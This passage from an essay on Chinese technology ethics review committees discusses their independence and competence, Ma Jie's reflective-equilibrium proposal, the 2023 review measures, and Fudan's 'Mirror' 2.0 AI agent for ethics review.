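Experience at American companies gives some support to this worry. Liu Xiao of McGill University told the Hangzhou forum about Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom Google dismissed after a disagreement over a paper that hadn't passed the company's internal review. Liu noted that ethics researchers in companies are both advocates for ethics and employees. Cao Jianfeng, of the research institute of the Chinese technology company Tencent, was more optimistic at the same event, arguing that company committees build up expertise that lawmakers can use later. Both could be right, since a committee can learn a lot about a product without having the power to stop it.

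The doubts about competence are partly about speed. In *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究*, Ma Jie argues that review rules stay fixed while technology changes, that committees face conflicting values, and that they struggle to combine knowledge from different disciplines. Ma's solution is "reflective equilibrium", a method from moral philosophy in which people adjust their judgements about particular cases, general principles and background theories until these fit together. A committee would have to reconsider its principles if it kept approving systems it later regretted, or if the principles led to an absurd refusal. This approach is close to Duan's idea of norms as provisional assumptions, but is more specific about how to revise them. It would also take time and skill that the surveyed organisations mostly seem to lack.

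No direct reply by Duan to either criticism is readily available. His proposals for open governance and better public understanding of ethics would help most with independence, because outsiders could see what a committee had approved. The 2023 measures require committees to publish their procedures and include someone from outside the organisation, but they don't reserve a seat for patients, users or other members of the public, who bear the lasting harm from the use of data. On competence, Duan called in 2022 for work across disciplines, which is sensible but doesn't produce enough experts for every company with an AI product.

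One response to the shortage is to automate part of the work. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) announced the second version of an AI agent system for ethics review, which philosophers and AI researchers at the university developed together. Such a tool could plausibly compare an application with the rules or point out a missing consent form, which would free committee members to discuss harder questions. Duan said in Hangzhou five years earlier that technology could make governance more efficient, but he warned against "machine bureaucracies" and against relying purely on technical solutions. His warning applies here because a committee that doesn't understand the AI system under review probably won't notice the AI reviewer's mistakes.
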